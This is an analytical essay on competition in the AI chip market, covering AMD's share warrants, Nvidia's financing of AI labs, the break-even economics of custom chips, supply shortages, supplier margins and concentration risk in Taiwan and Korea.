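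AMD offered unusual terms to win its share of the market. When OpenAI agreed to buy 6 gigawatts of GPUs in October 2025, AMD gave it a warrant, the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for one cent each. OpenAI gains this right in stages as it deploys the GPUs and AMD's share price rises, and the last stage requires a price of $600. Meta got a warrant for the same number of shares in February 2026, also for agreeing to buy 6 gigawatts of GPUs. Together, the warrants cover shares equal to about a fifth of AMD's existing total.

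At $600 a share, 160 million shares would be worth $96 billion, or $16 billion for each gigawatt that the customer buys. That is 40% of what Nvidia hopes to earn from a gigawatt of Rubin systems. The warrants are therefore a kind of discount that becomes large only if AMD does very well. AMD's existing shareholders pay for it, because each ends up owning a smaller part of the company.

Nvidia buys shares in its customers, whereas AMD gives its customers shares in AMD. By August, Nvidia had put almost $50 billion into the leading AI labs, and it also guarantees some of their financing. Both companies make it easier for a lab to buy their chips, but Nvidia gets a stake in the lab in return, which is a fairly clear sign that it has more bargaining power than AMD.

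Nvidia's help may still be partly a hidden price cut. Suppose a lab borrows $40 billion for equipment and repays it in five equal yearly instalments. If a guarantee from Nvidia lowers the interest rate from 10% to 7%, the lab saves $3.6 billion in interest, about as much as a 9% discount would save it. The guarantee wouldn't lower Nvidia's gross margin, although Nvidia would bear the risk that the lab can't pay. Competition may therefore have weakened Nvidia somewhat more than its margin suggests.

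### When does a custom chip pay?

A company that designs its own chip pays a large cost once and then saves on every chip it would otherwise have bought. If the design costs $500 million and each chip saves $10,000, the company breaks even at

$$\frac{\$500{,}000{,}000}{\$10{,}000}=50{,}000\ \text{chips}$$

Both inputs are assumptions, but companies' own figures give a rough check on the saving. Hock Tan, Broadcom's chief executive, expects to ship $350 billion of AI chips in two years and links them to about 30 gigawatts of capacity. That is just under $12 billion per gigawatt, without memory. A gigawatt would power about 850,000 of OpenAI's Jalapeño chips, and their HBM would add $3 billion at 2026 prices or nearly $7 billion at the prices expected for 2027. The total is $15 to $18 billion per gigawatt, compared with Nvidia's $40 billion.

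Only part of the remaining gap of more than $20 billion is a saving, because Nvidia's figure also includes CPUs and other equipment. If these account for half the gap, the customer saves around $13,000 per chip, so an estimate of $10,000 seems reasonable. Fifty thousand Jalapeños would need only about 60 megawatts, less than 1% of OpenAI's planned 10 gigawatts. The design cost hardly matters to a company of that size, but it would add $100,000 per chip for one that needs 5,000.

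The finished chip's performance matters much more. Suppose a GPU costs $40,000 and a custom chip costs $30,000. If the custom chip does only 80% as much work, the company needs 1.25 of them to replace each GPU, which costs $37,500. The saving shrinks to $2,500 per GPU replaced, and the break-even point rises to 250,000 custom chips. At 75%, there is no saving and the company never recovers the design cost.

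A custom chip can also pay for itself without running at scale. A company that gets $4,000 off each of a million GPUs by threatening to switch saves $4 billion, eight times the cost of the design. Companies rarely disclose such discounts, so it is hard to say how often this happens. Nvidia's margin has stayed steady, so any discounts have probably been small or limited to a few buyers.

This makes it harder to judge whether Meta's and Microsoft's programmes have struggled. Microsoft's first chip, Maia 100, clearly struggled. Its successor is in use, but how many have been deployed is less clear. Meta said in March 2026 that it had deployed hundreds of thousands of its MTIA chips, several times the break-even number in the first example. Most of their work was recommending content and choosing advertisements, so Meta's programme could have succeeded financially while doing little to replace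 GPUs for large language models. Meta's purchase of 6 gigawatts of GPUs from AMD is consistent with that.

### Whose chips are cheaper to run?

Vendors make large claims about cost. Tan said in September that Jalapeño can run frontier models at half the cost of a GPU, and that Google's TPU 8i is comparable to Rubin or better. Nvidia says that Rubin reduces the cost of a token to a thirty-fifth of what it is on the GB300. Tan's claim about the TPU 8i can't be true of single chips, because it has only 29% of Rubin's peak 4-bit speed and 39% of its bandwidth. He may have meant performance per dollar or per watt. (He also said that Broadcom was shipping the TPU 8i, which Tom's Hardware had attributed to MediaTek.)

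SemiAnalysis' comparisons show much smaller differences. In them, Jalapeño costs about as much per token as Rubin, and Google's Ironwood TPU is 18% cheaper than Nvidia's B200 on one model.

Electricity is a small part of a data centre's cost. Huang put the full cost of a gigawatt data centre at about $60 billion, including the $40 billion for Nvidia. Spread over five years, that is $12 billion a year. Running at full power, the site uses 8.8 terawatt-hours a year, which costs $0.7 billion at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Efficiency matters mainly because sites have a fixed supply of power, so a chip that produces 20% more tokens per watt lets the owner sell 20% more tokens from the same site.

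These figures also show how far Nvidia could cut its prices. To match a competitor whose total cost is 18% lower, it would have to cut its price per gigawatt from $40 billion to about $29 billion. With manufacturing costs of around $11 billion, its margin would still be about 62%. Nvidia hasn't come close to cutting that much, so either few buyers can get the cheaper alternative or most of them don't consider it equivalent.

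### Shortage protects the largest seller

The Bertrand model assumes that either firm could supply everyone. Suppose instead that buyers want 150,000 chips, Nvidia can make 100,000 and a competitor with a better and cheaper chip can make 20,000. The competitor sells all 20,000, and the other buyers still want more chips than Nvidia has. Nvidia has no reason to cut its price, and the competitor has little reason to charge much less than Nvidia.

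In August Nvidia's customers were planning purchases that would have doubled its revenue in fiscal 2028, but Nvidia forecast growth of 70% because it couldn't get enough supply. Huang said the entire supply chain was running at full capacity. Tan said Broadcom could ship "significantly more" than it forecast, but he wasn't sure that customers could deploy the chips on time. Although Broadcom doesn't sell memory, a customer who can't get memory can't use Broadcom's chips.

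Suppliers divide scarce capacity largely according to who committed to it early. Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter. At its October rate of spending on production, about $29 billion a quarter, these commitments would cover more than three years, but they would cover less than two years of the output it forecasts for fiscal 2028. Few competitors could make commitments this large, and a startup couldn't, even with an excellent design.

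Similar designs make this problem worse. If the leading chips used different memory and factories, a shortage of HBM or 3-nanometre wafers would limit only some of them, and the others could expand. Because nearly all of them need the same parts, a competitor usually has to take supply from another company before it can win a customer from Nvidia. Morgan Stanley, for example, cut its Trainium3 forecast partly because of competition for 3-nanometre capacity. Similar designs should make chips easier to substitute, but the shared supply limits keep buyers from switching in large numbers.

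Convergence could lower prices more once supply catches up with demand. Nvidia expects supply to remain a bottleneck until at least January 2028, so there may be no test before then of how much Nvidia can charge when buyers can choose freely.

### How much profit goes to suppliers?

Nvidia's suppliers could take its profits even if its competitors can't, but so far they have taken only a small part. In the October quarter, Nvidia's gross profit was about $87 billion, and the total cost of making its products was $29 billion, including wafers, packaging, memory, boards and assembly. Even if its suppliers had no costs, together they would have earned only a third as much as Nvidia.

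Memory makers are gaining, though. On quarterly revenue of $130 billion, a margin of 71.5% instead of 75% moves about $4.6 billion from Nvidia to its suppliers, mostly for memory. At Nvidia's forecasts for fiscal 2028, the difference is around $19 billion for the year. The memory makers earn far more than this from the wider shortage, but mostly on ordinary DRAM. Even if Samsung and SK hynix both had an operating margin of 80% on HBM, their combined profit from it in the third quarter would have been about $13 billion, compared with Nvidia's operating income of $77.5 billion.

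TSMC is harder to assess because it also makes phone and computer chips. Its position is strong because no other company could replace it soon. But its charges are only part of Nvidia's $29 billion, so it seems to have let its customers keep a lot of money. TSMC may keep its prices moderate so that those customers don't pay Intel or Samsung to become real alternatives.

Custom chips don't eliminate the middleman's profit either. Broadcom's revenue grew by $13.6 billion in a year and its adjusted cost of sales by $3.9 billion, so about 71 cents of each extra dollar was gross profit. Some of the growth came from software, which usually has higher margins than chips, so the figure for custom accelerators must be lower. Broadcom's overall adjusted gross margin fell from 78% to 75% as these chips became a larger part of its business. Tan told analysts to "stop focusing on gross margin" and look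 at operating margin, which rose. A company that replaces GPUs with custom chips still saves a lot, but part of the profit Nvidia would have made goes to Broadcom.

### One disruption, all the chips

Using several kinds of chip protects a buyer if one design fails or one vendor raises its prices, but it doesn't help much against an earthquake, blockade or long power failure in Taiwan. Suppose each of three suppliers has a 5% chance of a serious interruption in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance that all three are interrupted in the same year is about 1 in 8,000. If all three depend on the same factories, the chance is 1 in 20.

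A stoppage at TSMC would cut off new processor dies for nearly all the leading accelerators. A stoppage in South Korea would have almost the same effect, because most HBM comes from SK hynix and Samsung, and a package without its memory is useless. Each month without deliveries would cost Nvidia about $36 billion in data-centre revenue. Leading-edge wafers take about three months to make, so if the disruption ruined unfinished wafers, output would take at least that long to recover after production restarted.

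Inventories would reduce the impact, more for Nvidia than for others. NVIDIA (2026) reported $32 billion of inventory at the end of July, equal to almost four months of its manufacturing costs. Broadcom had less than two months' worth. Some of this inventory would be unusable, since GPU dies are no help without HBM.

Installed chips would keep running, so AI services wouldn't stop, but rental prices would probably rise very quickly. Among the large manufacturers, Huawei would be the least exposed, because most of its new chips need neither TSMC nor Korean memory. Samsung makes Groq's chips, so a stoppage in Taiwan wouldn't halt their production, but they depend on HBM-based chips for the rest of the work.

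### What sellers compete on now

As chips become more alike, sellers try to set themselves apart with the rest of the system. Nvidia sells complete racks with its own CPUs, GPUs and networks. These racks are most valuable to buyers who can't or don't want to assemble a system, such as smaller cloud companies, governments and ordinary businesses. Huang said these customers "don't buy custom chips", and they provide almost half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. Google's and Broadcom's progress matters to them only if someone offers a ready-built alternative.

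Networking is now a large business for both Nvidia and Broadcom. Nvidia's networking revenue rose by 18% in its July quarter alone, and sales of its Ethernet products grew 2.6-fold in a year. Broadcom's AI networking revenue more than doubled. Broadcom sells switches to customers that use GPUs as well as to those that use custom chips, so it can profit from a data centre even when Nvidia or AMD supplies the accelerators.

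Delivery dates can matter more than modest differences in speed. Huang said that land, power and buildings often have to be secured two or three years ahead, and Nvidia has begun to secure them itself. It arranged a site in Ohio through SoftBank's energy business, with an initial 4.25 gigawatts for OpenAI. The site will host only Nvidia's chips, so OpenAI couldn't use another company's chips there even if it could easily move its models to them. The site could go through several generations of hardware over 20 years.

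Financing may be the most important of these new forms of competition, because the AI labs want more equipment than they can pay for or borrow against. Nvidia has announced partnerships with six large financial firms that aim to raise over $500 billion from outside investors, although the final agreements weren't yet in place in August. It also guarantees smaller cloud companies a minimum income from part of their capacity and takes a share of what they earn above that minimum. Broadcom has a similar financing arrangement with Apollo and Blackstone, two of Nvidia's six partners, for more than 20 gigawatts of OpenAI's and Anthropic's equipment by the end of 2028. Millward reports that the first $35 billion, for Anthropic, closed in June.

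Nvidia acknowledges that some people call its support circular, because it helps fund purchases of its own products. It expects labs that rely on its balance sheet to provide about a quarter of its business in fiscal 2028. It considers the risk limited because other customers could use the same GPUs if a lab couldn't pay. That argument is good if one lab gets into trouble while chips are scarce, but much weaker if demand for AI falls everywhere, because the other customers would then have idle GPUs too.
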